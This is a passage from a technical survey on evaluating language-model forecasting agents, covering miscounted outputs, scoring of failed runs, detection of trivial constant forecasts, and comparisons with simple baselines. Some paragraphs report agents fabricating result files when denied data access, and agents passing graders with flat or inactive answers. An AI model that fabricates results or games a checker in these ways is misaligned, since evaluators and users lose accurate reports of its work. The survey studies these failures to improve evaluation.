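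With event descriptions, the average grid input was slightly shorter, at 74,980 tokens, and the agent still had to predict the load from the same kind of history. But all five GPT-4o systems succeeded more often. The plain prompt's success rate rose from 14 to 38 per cent, and MetaGPT's rose from 16 to 64 per cent. On the laboratory series, all five succeeded less often with the description. Something in the prompt other than its length clearly matters, though Weng and colleagues do not identify it.

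Forecast length does not explain the pattern either. The laboratory example needs only 32 values, and about half of those runs failed, while the retail example needs 112. The total amount of output does not explain it any better. Each hospital task covers six vital signs, so the printed example needs 6 × 29 = 174 numbers, slightly more than the 168 in the grid example.

Weng and colleagues shortened the histories in a separate experiment but report only the effect on multiple-choice accuracy. To find the cause, an evaluator would have to keep the series fixed and vary the length of the history, the horizon, and the number of accompanying variables one at a time.

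### How a model writes the wrong number of values

In a direct forecast, the language model writes one token at a time, and a number such as 1.0051 usually takes several. After each complete number, the model produces either a comma, which continues the list, or a closing bracket, which ends it. No separate counter tracks how many values it has written, so the choice depends on how well the model can infer the count from the text so far.

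A small chance of error at each step can add up. Suppose that after each value, a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending the list too early. It would reach the 29th value in 87 per cent of attempts, the 168th in 43 per cent and the 720th in 3 per cent.

**Counting.** Models count short lists well. *The Position Curse* (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to count the items in lists of up to 20. The 2-billion-parameter model was right 78 per cent of the time, the 4-billion model 96 per cent and the 9-billion model 100 per cent. Writing a short list is harder for some models. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) asked models to list between one and ten records from a passage of about 10,000 tokens, without numbering them. Qwen3-8B produced a completely correct list in 297 of 300 cases, and Gemma-4-E4B in 229.

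Even much stronger models can return the wrong number of values when the list is long. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models released in May and June 2026 on 10,000 forecasting tasks. Each cell below gives the percentages of outputs that were the right length, too long and too short.

| System | 30 to 60 values | 480 or 600 values | 720 or 900 values |
|---|---|---|---|
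| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 / 0.0 / 0.1 | 38.9 / 54.0 / 7.1 | 40.5 / 51.8 / 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.8 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 2.3 / 48.4 / 49.3 | 1.2 / 34.0 / 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with forecasting and code tools | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

The prompt stated the required number of values twice and told the model to count them before finishing, but this did not prevent wrong counts. The benchmark has no horizons between 60 and 480, so it does not show at what length these errors begin. The TemporalBench examples with 112 and 168 values fall in this gap.

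*LIFEBench* (2025), a general test of how well models follow instructions about length, found that they often fall far short when they have to write long texts, which supports Ye and colleagues' point about early stopping. This fits about half of Claude's wrong outputs at medium horizons and most at long ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote too many values, which early stopping cannot explain. Its errors also did not build up at the steady rate assumed in the calculation above. If they had, its success rate would have fallen from 39 per cent at 480 values to about 24 per cent at 720, but it was 40 per cent.

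**Truncation.** An output can also end early because it reaches the token limit. In *Univariate to Multivariate* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models reached their maximum length when forecasting nine variables over 48 steps, and the number of usable lines became erratic. *Fidel-TS* reports cut-off forecasts even when the text should have fit within the limit.

Evaluators can separate truncation from miscounting. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) keeps the token limit fixed, labels every reply that used it up without giving an answer, and excludes results that depend on the limit from its conclusions about counting. Liu and colleagues allowed 16,000 output tokens, which should be ample for 720 short numbers unless the model's reasoning uses up much of the allowance. The limit cannot explain why a list is too long.

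Language models split numbers into fragments, which may make it harder for them to keep track of where each value is. *Beyond Tokenization* (2026) tested this with Qwen-3-0.6B, a very small language model. When the model read the series as text, 46 per cent of its forecasts had the right length. This rose to 59.6 per cent when an added component turned each value into a single input unit. Even a component with random, untrained settings raised it to 55.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from no longer splitting the numbers. Retraining all of the text version's parameters brought no improvement.

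The experiment changed only how the model read the history. The model still wrote its forecasts as text, so the experiment does not show how splitting affects the output. Single units also shorten the input, which could account for part of the gain. A better model helped much more than a better input format. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger, read the series as text and returned the right length in 98.4 per cent of cases.

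Small models are still unreliable. Zhao and colleagues could not parse 49 to 80 per cent of the answers from small Qwen3.5 models, although each answer needed only 24 numbers. But *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) tested three language models on forecasting company accounts up to 20 periods ahead, and they returned a forecast for nearly every requested figure. Capable models can evidently handle short lists in a clear format.

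### Remedies

**Producing the list with code** is the remedy with the largest measured effect. MoiraiAgent, in the last row of the table above, runs the same GPT-5.6 Sol but has tools. It reads the history from a file, calls a forecasting model that returns a list of exactly the right length, and adjusts this list with code. The share of long forecasts with the right length rose from about 40 to 100 per cent. Liu and colleagues changed several things at once, including requiring the agent to submit a list of finite numbers with the exact length, but the main reason for the rise is probably that the language model never has to write out 720 values. An ordinary program that fills an array of fixed size would have the same advantage. The grader should then read the saved file, because a model that copies its results into a written reply can miscount them again.

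Schema-constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a specified format. If the format requires exactly 12 values, the model cannot stop at 11 or add a 13th. No published test appears to have measured how much this helps with forecasts. Evaluators should check that their provider enforces the number of items, since a format may specify only field names and data types. The constraint guarantees nothing about the values themselves. A model that would have stopped after 450 of 480 values has to add 30 more, which could be filler.

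*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write countdown markers into its text so that it can read off how much is left to write. A step number or timestamp next to each value in a forecast could make the counting visible in the same way. This would make the output longer, and its effect on forecasts still needs testing.

**The scaffold can run the five checks before submission and allow one repair.** If a check fails, it can return a specific message, such as "expected 480 values, received 463". The message must not reveal anything about the true values. How much a second attempt helps depends on why the first one failed. If failures were independent, one retry would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of usable forecasts from 38.9 per cent to about 63 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 2.3 per cent to only 4.5 per cent.

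In practice the gain may be smaller, because the same task can fail repeatedly. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) found in *WhatIf-Bench* that asking for many quantiles (several possible values for each step) made outputs longer and caused formatting errors that persisted across retries. A repair attempt therefore makes most sense for occasional slips, such as a stray sentence before the list. An agent that gets the length wrong most of the time should use code to produce the list instead. The evaluator should publish the valid-output rate before and after repair, since a user without the repair step will get the rate before repair.

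### How to score the runs that still fail

How the grader treats failed runs can change a result as much as the forecasts do. Suppose an agent returns a usable forecast on 40 of 100 tasks, with half the error of the last-value baseline, and the baseline's error is the same on every task. If the grader ignores the other 60 tasks, the skill score is 0.5. If it substitutes the last-value forecast on those tasks, the average error is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 of the baseline's, and the skill score is 0.2.

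*PRICE* calculates every error on valid outputs only. Zhao and colleagues also score each model on its own valid answers, but they then recalculate the results with the last value in place of the invalid ones. Liu and colleagues cut surplus values and pad lists that are too short. This keeps every task in the comparison, but it combines the agent's counting errors with its forecasting errors. Also, if a value is missing near the start of a list, all the later values are one step too early, and adding a value at the end does not correct that.

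Another approach is to compare systems only on tasks where all of them returned a valid forecast. This is fair to each system, but the result depends on which systems are included. In *Beyond Tokenization*, one model never produced a forecast of the right length, and the others all gave valid answers on only 79 forecasting tasks. The paper's own model had a mean squared error of about 32,000 on those tasks. When it was compared with DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, 221 tasks qualified and its error was about 82,000, because the weakest systems had limited the first comparison to easier tasks.

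For a test of a single agent, replacing failed runs with the main baseline's forecast is usually the most practical choice, because it keeps all tasks and gives no credit for failing. The valid-output rate still has to appear next to the score. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts of events, records whether the grader could evaluate each answer and checks only the valid answers for correctness. A test of numerical forecasts can also keep validity and accuracy separate by saving, for every run, the first check that failed, or the forecast error if the output passed every check.

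## Detecting forecasts that only repeat the last value or the mean

A list that repeats the last reading twelve times passes all five format checks, and its error may look reasonable. TSAIA, the benchmark behind the grid-load example, uses an error threshold to reject such answers, but its results indicate that a threshold catches few of them.

### TSAIA's tasks and success rules

Ye and colleagues sorted TSAIA's 1,054 questions into four groups. In the 201 forecasting questions, the agent must predict electricity load with weather data (65), without it (68) or for several grids at once (68). In another 426, it must mark anomalies in a series or work out which variables influence which. The rest are mostly about finance. In 277 of them, the agent must make a calculation, forecast a price or devise a trading strategy, and the other 150 are multiple choice.

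Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 answered by writing Python. They had up to six turns, but the system prompt asked for the solution in a single block of code, which may have discouraged them from checking their first attempt.

Each kind of task in TSAIA has its own success rule. The last column below, which is not part of TSAIA, gives an answer that could pass without any analysis.

| Task | Success rule | Trivial answer that can pass |
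|---|---|---|
| Load forecast | Right shape, constraint met, MAPE below 1 | The last value, repeated |
| Anomaly labels | A 0 or 1 for every time step, F1 above 0 | Marking every step as an anomaly |
| Causal links | Matrix of the right shape that respects the given knowledge | The stated share of links, placed at random |
| Risk and return figures | One number, absolute error below 0.05 | Zero, if the true figure is small |
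| Trading | A signal of the right length, no loss | Never buying |

F1 combines the share of anomalies that the agent found with the share of its alarms that were right. A list of zeros finds no anomalies and has an F1 of 0, so here the rule does reject the most obvious trivial answer. But it would also reject that list when the data contain no anomalies and the list is correct.

### Success rates on load forecasting

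The table gives success rates in per cent. The ramp limit caps the change from one value to the next, and the variability limit caps how much the forecast fluctuates. Judging by the percentages, each cell covers 15 to 17 questions, so one question changes a rate by about six points.

| Data and limit | GPT-4o | Qwen-Max | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.0 | Codestral | DeepSeek-R |
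|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weather: maximum | 50 | 75 | 56 | 88 | 100 | 19 | 31 | 94 |
| With weather: minimum | 76 | 82 | 65 | 82 | 88 | 18 | 59 | 100 |
| With weather: ramp | 46 | 80 | 53 | 93 | 80 | 13 | 47 | 93 |
| With weather: variability | 47 | 76 | 29 | 29 | 76 | 6 | 35 | 94 |
| Load only: maximum | 100 | 94 | 94 | 100 | 94 | 41 | 100 | 71 |
| Load only: minimum | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 88 | 29 | 71 | 88 |
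| Load only: ramp | 76 | 100 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 24 | 88 | 76 |
| Load only: variability | 82 | 88 | 82 | 65 | 76 | 41 | 71 | 65 |
| Several grids: maximum | 76 | 88 | 47 | 88 | 94 | 47 | 12 | 88 |
| Several grids: minimum | 76 | 88 | 24 | 94 | 94 | 18 | 29 | 94 |
| Several grids: ramp | 65 | 65 | 88 | 88 | 94 | 29 | 29 | 100 |
| Several grids: variability | 41 | 59 | 53 | 41 | 59 | 35 | 29 | 53 |

Ye and colleagues observe that models did better under the maximum and minimum limits than under the ramp and variability limits. A flat forecast automatically satisfies the ramp and variability limits, so if agents had regularly submitted flat forecasts, those limits would have some of the highest success rates in the table. Most of the failures under them probably came from crashed code or forecasts that moved too much. Llama 3.1 is an exception on several grids, with success rates of 88 per cent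 under the ramp limit against 47 and 24 per cent under the maximum and minimum.

Ye and colleagues also break down GPT-4o's failures. On load questions with weather data, 38.5 per cent of runs crashed or reached no solution, 3.1 per cent had the wrong format or shape, 1.5 per cent broke the constraint and 1.5 per cent (one question in 65) were trivial or inadequate. A forecast counts as trivial or inadequate only if its MAPE is 1 or more, so the breakdown doesn't show how many of the 36 successful forecasts were flat.

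On one kind of anomaly question, GPT-4o's main failure was giving trivial answers, which it did in 46.5 per cent of 142 runs. These questions include a stretch of data without anomalies, which the agent should use to decide how large a deviation must be to count as an anomaly. GPT-4o often returned all zeros. Ye and colleagues attribute this to difficulty assembling a workflow of several steps. The program may not have crashed, because a program that runs properly but sets its threshold too high also returns all zeros.

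### What a MAPE below 1 lets through

A forecast of zero has a MAPE of exactly 1 and only just fails this rule, while almost any constant of a sensible size passes. In the four-point example, the last-value forecast (MAPE about 0.07) and the mean forecast (MAPE 0.17) pass easily, and any other constant above 0 and below 28.8 would also pass. The rule excludes little more than zeros, negative numbers and forecasts about twice too high.

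One result suggests that even near-zero forecasts were counted as successful. On ramp questions for several grids, Gemini 2.0 has an average MAPE of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00. These figures cover only its successful answers, about five out of 17, and each of those needed a MAPE below 1. Their errors must therefore all have been just under 1, as forecasts close to zero would produce. This is an inference from two rounded numbers. Forecasts of almost exactly double the load would also fit, but five of them would be very odd.

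A forecast of exactly zero should have failed, unless the grader adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as some implementations do. If the grids' loads are in the thousands of megawatts, a placeholder of 0.01 would pass, as would a forecast that the program had rescaled to between 0 and 1 and never converted back.

Two neighbouring entries support this reading. Under the variability limit, Gemini's six successful answers have an average error of 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Five near-zero forecasts and one with an error of 0.38 would produce those figures. A near-zero forecast would normally break the minimum limit, and under that limit Gemini's three successful answers have an average error of only 0.01.

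Llama 3.1 also had large errors on several grids, from 0.46 to 0.73. Under the ramp limit, it succeeded on 88 per cent of questions with a MAPE of 0.73, while GPT-4o succeeded on 65 per cent with a MAPE of 0.19. A ranking by success rate puts Llama first, although its MAPE was almost four times as high as GPT-4o's.

The trading rule seems to have rewarded inaction in the same way. Llama succeeded on 96 per cent of trading questions, compared with 63 per cent for the next-best model. But Llama's cumulative return and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) were both 0.00, so it probably traded very little. Ye and colleagues describe its trading results as competitive.

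### Could the stock forecasts be the last price?

Ye and colleagues rate the models' price forecasts as moderate to strong. Qwen-Max, DeepSeek and DeepSeek-R each had an average MAPE of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the paper has no last-price baseline to compare them with.

As a rough estimate of what such a baseline might score, suppose a share price follows a random walk and its daily changes have a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Repeating the last price then misses by about 1.6 per cent on average after one day. With the square-root growth described earlier, the average error across a 20-trading-day forecast is about 4.9 per cent. If the standard deviation is 3 per cent, the average error is about the same across an eight-day forecast.

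Repeating the last price could easily explain an error of 0.05. The three models may have had identical results because they submitted nearly the same numbers, or because a few very volatile shares dominated every model's average. Scoring the last price as a forecast on the same 23 questions would show whether the models did any better, and reading their code would show whether they had repeated it.

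### Four checks for a trivial forecast

**Distance.** Let f be the agent's forecast, b a trivial forecast and y the true value. Then:

distance = average of |f − b| / average of |y − b|

A distance of 0 means the agent's forecast is an exact copy of the trivial one. Dividing by the trivial forecast's own error makes the distance independent of the units. The distance also limits the skill score, because the agent's error can't differ from the trivial forecast's by more than the average gap between the two forecasts. At a distance of 0.05, the skill score lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so 0.05 is a reasonable level at which to flag a run, though any cut-off is a judgement.

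A skill score near zero does not imply a small distance, as three forecasts for the four-point example show.

| Forecast | Skill against last value | Distance from last value |
|---|---|---|
| 14.1, 14, 14, 13.9 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 14, 15, 14, 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12, 16, 13, 17 | 0 | 2.0 |

The forecast in the bottom row predicts every rise and fall but exaggerates their size. It has the same error as the last-value forecast, although the two forecasts are very different.

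The evaluator should calculate the distance to every one-line baseline and to any forecast that the agent was given. *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses a strict version of this test. Its prompts include a forecast from a time-series foundation model, and the test checks whether the language model's final forecast equals the supplied one after parsing and post-processing. If a trivial forecast has zero error, the distance is undefined, and the evaluator can divide by the history's average step, Q, instead.

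**Variation.** Dividing the forecast's average step by Q gives 0 for any flat line, including constants that the evaluator didn't think to list, such as the median or the load limit. A good forecast can also have a low ratio, because it leaves out random movements and so varies less than the history. Calculating the ratio for a fitted method such as ETS gives a useful comparison. A copy of the last full cycle has a ratio near 1, so only the distance check will find it.

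Peaks and troughs offer another way to compare shapes. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent with a reward that matches peaks and troughs in the forecast to true ones within two time steps. The hit rates for peaks and troughs each make up 10 per cent of the reward, and accuracy makes up 70 per cent. A flat line should score no hits, but if the code counts any point at least as high as its neighbours as a peak, every point on a flat line is a peak. A flat line at the true average of the future values would also earn about 0.41 of the 0.70 available for accuracy.

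**Code and transcript.** The agent's code may contain an error handler that fills the answer with a constant, a line that replaces missing values with zero, or a mean repeated over the horizon. Ye and colleagues print a DeepSeek-R run on causal links in which one version of the program sets a correlation to 0 if it is undefined or the data are too short. This is fairly harmless in that task, but a forecasting program written the same way could return a row of zeros without any error message.

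A fallback branch in the code doesn't prove that the program used it. To check, the evaluator can make the branch raise an error and rerun the program. A flat forecast can also come from a method that worked as intended. Simple exponential smoothing always produces one, and automatic ARIMA software sometimes selects the last-value rule as the best model.

Error figures and counts of tool calls are poor substitutes for reading the record of a run. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, including GPT-6 Astra, in a scaffold that saves every version of a forecast and its source. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost the same number of tool calls per task, 14.9 and 14.5, but created an average of 1.41 and 1.04 versions of their forecasts. *CastWorld* also compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Qwen3.5-9B on tasks where their errors were within 10 per cent of each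 other. DeepSeek scored 16.9 points higher on the quality of its process, mainly because it did more to check its forecasts. None of *CastWorld*'s scores tests directly for flat forecasts, so the results don't show how often current models submit them.

**A series with an obvious pattern.** The last check is to rerun the agent on a history where a constant forecast is clearly wrong, such as a repeating cycle of 10, 20, 30 and 20, rescaled to the range of the original series. The length, horizon and instructions should stay the same, except that any constraint must allow the cycle. Before rescaling, forecasting the mean gives an average error of 5, while repeating the cycle gives none. Following the cycle shows that the agent can produce a forecast that varies, but if it still returns a constant, it has a problem that the original data can't explain.

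An agent that forecasts an obvious pattern correctly may still miss a weak one in noisy data. Adding noise in stages and running a fitted method on the same series gives a better idea of when the agent falls back on the last value or the mean even though the pattern is still detectable.

### Finding the cause

A trivial forecast may be the best available. If not, the agent may have hedged by choosing a middling value to avoid a large error. Its program may also have crashed and fallen back on a constant, or a constant may have been the easiest way to satisfy a constraint. The table shows what an evaluator would typically see in each case.

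| Cause | Fitted methods on the same data | Series with an obvious pattern | Code and transcript | Without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available | No better than the constant | Agent follows the pattern | Normal run, perhaps with a comparison of methods | Still flat |
| Hedging | Better | Agent follows the pattern, perhaps too weakly | Normal run; the agent shrinks or discards a more varied forecast | Still flat |
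| Crash and fallback | Often better | Flat if the same fault recurs | Error, timeout or default value | Still flat |
| Constraint | Often better | Flat if the constraint still applies | Clipping, smoothing or repeated attempts to pass | Forecast varies |

Fitted methods provide the main evidence that a constant forecast is the best available. If ETS and ARIMA can't beat the constant when tested at several earlier dates, there is little reason to blame the agent for submitting it. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024) treats a last-value forecast that reliably beats other methods as a strong hint that the data are unpredictable.

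**Hedging.** The evidence for hedging is indirect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models 40 past values of an autoregressive process and asked them to forecast the next two. They compared the process's true persistence (phi in the earlier formula) with the persistence implied by the forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was, which kept their forecasts too close to the last value. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came closer to the true persistence. All of these models are now old, and they forecast directly without writing code, so the result may not apply to a current agent that writes code.

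An evaluator can easily reuse this design by simulating many series with a phi of 0.5 and regressing the agent's one-step forecasts on the last values. The ideal slope is 0.5. Repeating the last value gives a slope of 1, and always forecasting the long-run mean gives 0. A slope of 0.8 would show that the forecasts tend to stay too close to the last value, which is hard to see in any single run.

Even then, the agent may have misjudged the process without being cautious. Changing the scoring rule in the instructions can help distinguish caution from misjudgment. If the agent's forecasts become more varied when it is told that large errors carry no extra penalty, caution is the likelier explanation.

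**Crash and fallback** is the most clearly documented cause, although most of the documentation comes from tasks other than forecasting. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that started training a model in the background and ended its turn to wait for the scaffold to resume it. The scaffold shut down before training finished, so the agent never submitted a prediction. The log still recorded the run as a success because the process had exited cleanly.

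In some tests, a constant forecast can come from the grader instead of the agent. The grader in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) replaces every missing prediction with an uninformative default, such as a confidence of 0.5. If an agent delivered no predictions, the scored list would still look complete, with the same answer throughout. The evaluator should therefore compare the agent's own file with the list that the grader scored.

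A scaffold can also intervene earlier, as in the forecasting agent *CastFlow* (2026). When the agent runs out of retries, its scaffold uses a previous answer with a valid structure or, if there is none, a ready-made forecast that combines several models. CastFlow keeps these fallbacks separate from answers that passed its own review, which would be good practice for other scaffolds too.

Agents sometimes invent results when they can't reach the data. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), coding agents were denied access to a data service. In the standard set-up, Qwen3-8B still wrote a result file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six, and those results must have been fabricated. With an added software layer that changed how errors reached the agent, neither model wrote a file in any of 12 runs, and both always reported the problem. The samples are tiny, but the results are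 a good reason to check that a forecasting program read the history.

TSAIA's figures are only weak evidence that the constraint leads agents to submit constant forecasts. Llama's trading results and its high success rate under the ramp limit on several grids are consistent with this explanation, but neither proves it without the code. The direct test is to remove the constraint and run the task again. Another test is to replace it with one that a constant forecast would break, such as a minimum difference between the highest and lowest value.

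Clipping can also produce a flat forecast. If an agent predicts loads above the permitted maximum, its program may cut every value down to that limit. The resulting flat line matches neither the last value nor the mean, and the original forecast, which may have been good, remains only in the code's intermediate results.

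## Why direct forecasts are often no better than simple methods

A forecast can pass every format check and vary from step to step but be less accurate than one from a simple statistical method. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often this happens with direct forecasts. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 could match specialised forecasting models without any training on the target data.

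### Writing a series as digits

LLMTime treats forecasting as text completion, and most of the method consists of formatting the numbers so that the model can continue them. GPT-3 splits the number 42235630 into the tokens 422, 35 and 630, and altering a single digit can change the split completely. LLMTime avoids this in four steps.

1. **Rescale.** It divides the series by a constant so that most values lie below 1. A few stay above 1, so the model sees that the number of digits can change.
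2. **Encode.** It puts a space between digits, which makes each digit a separate token, and a comma between time steps. It also drops the decimal point, because every value has the same number of decimals. With two decimals, the series 0.123, 1.23, 12.3, 123.0 becomes "1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0".
3. **Continue.** The model extends the string, typically 20 times, with some randomness in each attempt.
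4. **Decode.** LLMTime turns the strings back into numbers and takes the median at each time step.

The right format depends on the model. LLaMA-2 already reads one digit at a time, so the extra spaces made its forecasts worse.

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime against ARIMA and several neural networks on three collections of benchmark series. LLMTime had the lowest or second-lowest MAE on each collection. They attribute this to language models' tendency toward simple and repetitive continuations, which suits series with a regular cycle. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, which they attribute to how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and probably also to its training as a chat assistant.

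### Linear models fitted to the same history

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*, objected that the neural networks LLMTime had beaten were outdated. They added two linear models to the comparison, DLinear-S and RLinear-S, which learn only from the history in the language model's prompt. On three of the datasets, this history has 384 time steps. They cut it into overlapping windows of 192 steps, and each linear model learns to predict the second half of a window from the first.

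The table shows the MAE over the next 192 steps, on rescaled data. The language models' results use LLMTime's format and the median of five attempts. N-BEATS is a neural network for forecasting.

| Method | Electricity transformers | Exchange rates | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.360 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.246 | 0.465 | 0.166 |
| ARIMA | 0.340 | 0.346 | 0.310 |
| N-BEATS | 0.280 | 0.381 | 0.217 |
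| DLinear-S | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.164 |
| RLinear-S | 0.182 | 0.257 | 0.139 |

GPT-4o beat ARIMA on two of the three datasets but lost to both linear models on all three, so comparing it with ARIMA alone would have overstated its performance.

These results cover only the last window of each series. Park and colleagues also ran a test over the whole test period, with one main variable per dataset. In that test, GPT-4o's error on the transformer data was 0.339, compared with 0.139 for RLinear-S. The gap was smaller on exchange rates, where GPT-4o's error was 0.329 and RLinear-S's was 0.297.

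The comparison slightly favours the linear models because they learned from all the variables in a dataset together, while the language model saw one variable at a time. The tables do not include a last-value forecast, which is the obvious baseline for exchange rates, so they do not show whether any of these methods beat it on that data.

### Why noise hurts

Park and colleagues noticed that LLMTime's best results came from unusually clean data. GPT-4 continued mathematical curves, such as a sine wave multiplied by a straight line, almost perfectly. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale, GPT-4's error rose sharply.

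On eight real series without added noise, GPT-4 was about level with the linear models, with an error of 0.696 against 0.707 for DLinear-S. Adding random noise raised GPT-4's MAE by 5 per cent, fixed shifts raised it by 13 per cent, and missing values by 31 per cent. For Llama 3 70B, the increases were 27, 17 and 21 per cent. The linear models' errors rose by at most 4 per cent.

The paper's subtitle, "Small Noise Can Break Large Models", is rather strong for a 5 per cent increase. It fits the smaller Llama 3 8B better, since random noise raised that model's error by 43 per cent.

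Park and colleagues suspect that writing numbers as digits makes the forecasts worse. The numbers 199 and 201 are almost equal, but they differ in every digit, so a small change in value can change the text a lot. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Another possible reason is that language models tend to copy past values when they should average them. The transformer data have a reading every 15 minutes, so a history of 384 readings covers four days. Suppose each reading is a fixed daily pattern plus independent noise with variance v. Copying yesterday's values would be perfect without noise, but with it the expected squared error is 2v, because both the copied value and the true value contain noise. Averaging the same time of day over all four days reduces this to 1.25v.

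A model that mainly copies would therefore do very well on clean curves and lose to a fitted method on noisy data. This fits Gruver and colleagues' remark about repetition, but copying is probably only part of the explanation. In the experiment with mathematical curves, copying would add an error of only about 0.001.

Smoothing or lengthening the history did not help GPT-4o much. Smoothing lowered its error on the transformer data from 0.232 to 0.200, just below DLinear-S's error but still above RLinear-S's. The same smoothing made its exchange-rate forecasts slightly worse. Doubling the length of the history raised its error on the transformer data from 0.232 to 0.330, even though a longer history should make it easier to separate pattern from noise.

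Lowering the model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.1, which makes its choices less random, more than doubled the transformer error, from 0.232 to 0.526. This may be partly because the median of five nearly identical attempts is no better than any one of them. Evaluators who choose a low temperature to make results reproducible could therefore underestimate how well direct forecasts can do.

### Forecasting networks with a language model inside

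Critics of language-model forecasting often cite *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024), which is about a quite different kind of system. The three systems it examined, OneFitsAll, Time-LLM and CALF, place GPT-2 or LLaMA in the middle of a larger neural network. An encoder turns the series into vectors, the language model processes them, and a final layer converts the result into forecast values. The network trains on past data from the dataset it will forecast.

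Tan and colleagues made three versions of each system by removing the language model, replacing it with a single attention layer (a basic component of language models), or replacing it with one small transformer block. They trained these versions and compared the errors on 13 datasets using two error measures, for 26 comparisons per system. A version without the language model had the lowest error in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll.

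These counts compare three changed versions with one original, so if all four were equally good, a changed version would still come first in about 19.5 of 26 comparisons by chance. The OneFitsAll result therefore suggests that the language model made no difference. For Time-LLM, removing or replacing the language model seems to have helped, though often only a little. On one transformer dataset, for example, removing it lowered the MAE from 0.315 to 0.307.

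Two further tests support the same conclusion. Replacing the language model's pretrained weights with random ones before training did not make the forecasts worse. Shuffling the order of the input hurt the systems with a language model about as much as those without one, so there was no sign that the language model was especially good at processing sequences. Including it made training and forecasting up to about a thousand times slower.

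The study is good evidence against putting a language model inside a trained forecasting network, but it provides little evidence about how well a current model forecasts from a prompt. In these networks, the language model never writes a digit and cannot reason in words or run code. The trained layers around it can learn the dataset's patterns from thousands of examples, which may leave it with little to add. A prompted agent has no such layers and depends on what its language model already learned. GPT-2 and the first LLaMA are also far weaker than current models.

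A 2025 article in the trade publication Risk.net, *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, mixes the two up. It uses the study to argue that language models are ill-suited to forecasting. It also reports that Turnleaf Analytics, an inflation-forecasting firm, compared its own simpler models with ChatGPT and with ready-made forecasting models from Google and Amazon. The firm's co-founder calls these models' errors "very large" but gives no figures. The article also warns that outcomes can leak into historical tests, but leakage would make direct forecasts look better than they are, so it cannot explain a poor score.

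### Five possible causes, tested on tables

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki tested possible causes one at a time, using classification rather than forecasting. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of labelled rows, such as patients with and without heart disease, and asked it to label further rows in a single reply without tools.

They first checked whether the model already knew the data. They removed every row of one class from the examples, so the prompt couldn't reveal that class's label, and asked the model to label those rows. It still recovered the original labels almost perfectly for two famous datasets, on irises and breast cancer. They excluded datasets like these from the main analysis, which left 11 of 19.

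In the table below, a score of 0 means no better than always guessing the most common class, and 1 matches the best classical method on the original data.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap | Move one class away from the other in five steps | The model improved less than any classical method and reached only about 0.4 with the classes fully apart |
| The text format hides the columns | Add the correct answer as one column among up to 60 others | At or near the maximum for most table widths |
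| Long decimals confuse the model | Round all values to 1, 4 or 8 decimals | No change |
| Too many answers in one reply | Ask for all the test rows, half of them or a quarter at a time | 0.42, 0.41 and 0.41 |
| Too many input columns | Replace the columns with random mixtures of them, from a single column up to the original number | The model got worse with more columns, while every classical method stayed level or improved |

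With about 16 or more columns, the model was no better than guessing the most common class on most datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki then took two-column problems and spread the same information over as many as 64 columns. The model's accuracy again fell quickly, while the classical methods remained accurate.

These tests support only one of the five causes, the number of columns, but they do not fully rule out the others. Finding an answer in one column is easier than combining thirty, so the text format could still make combining harder. Rounding shortens the numbers but leaves them as strings of digits. The correlation with the number of columns is also fairly weak on the real datasets, at −0.21.

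Forecasting may involve a similar difficulty. A linear model that predicts the next hour from the last 24 treats each hour as a separate input, like a column in a table. If a language model cannot weigh that many numbers together, it might rely on the last few. However, long histories may be easier to handle than wide tables, because neighbouring values in a series are usually similar and their order carries information. An evaluator could test for this difficulty by simulating series in which the next value depends on one, four or sixteen earlier values, and comparing the agent with a fitted autoregression on each.

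### Instructions to reason

Telling a model to analyse the whole series might reduce any over-reliance on recent values. *Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting* (Yang, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. The basic prompt named the quantity, the place and the dates, listed 15 daily values and asked for the next one. The other prompts added instructions on how to reason. The table gives the MAE for five of the seven prompts.

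| Prompt | Visitors | Temperature | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|
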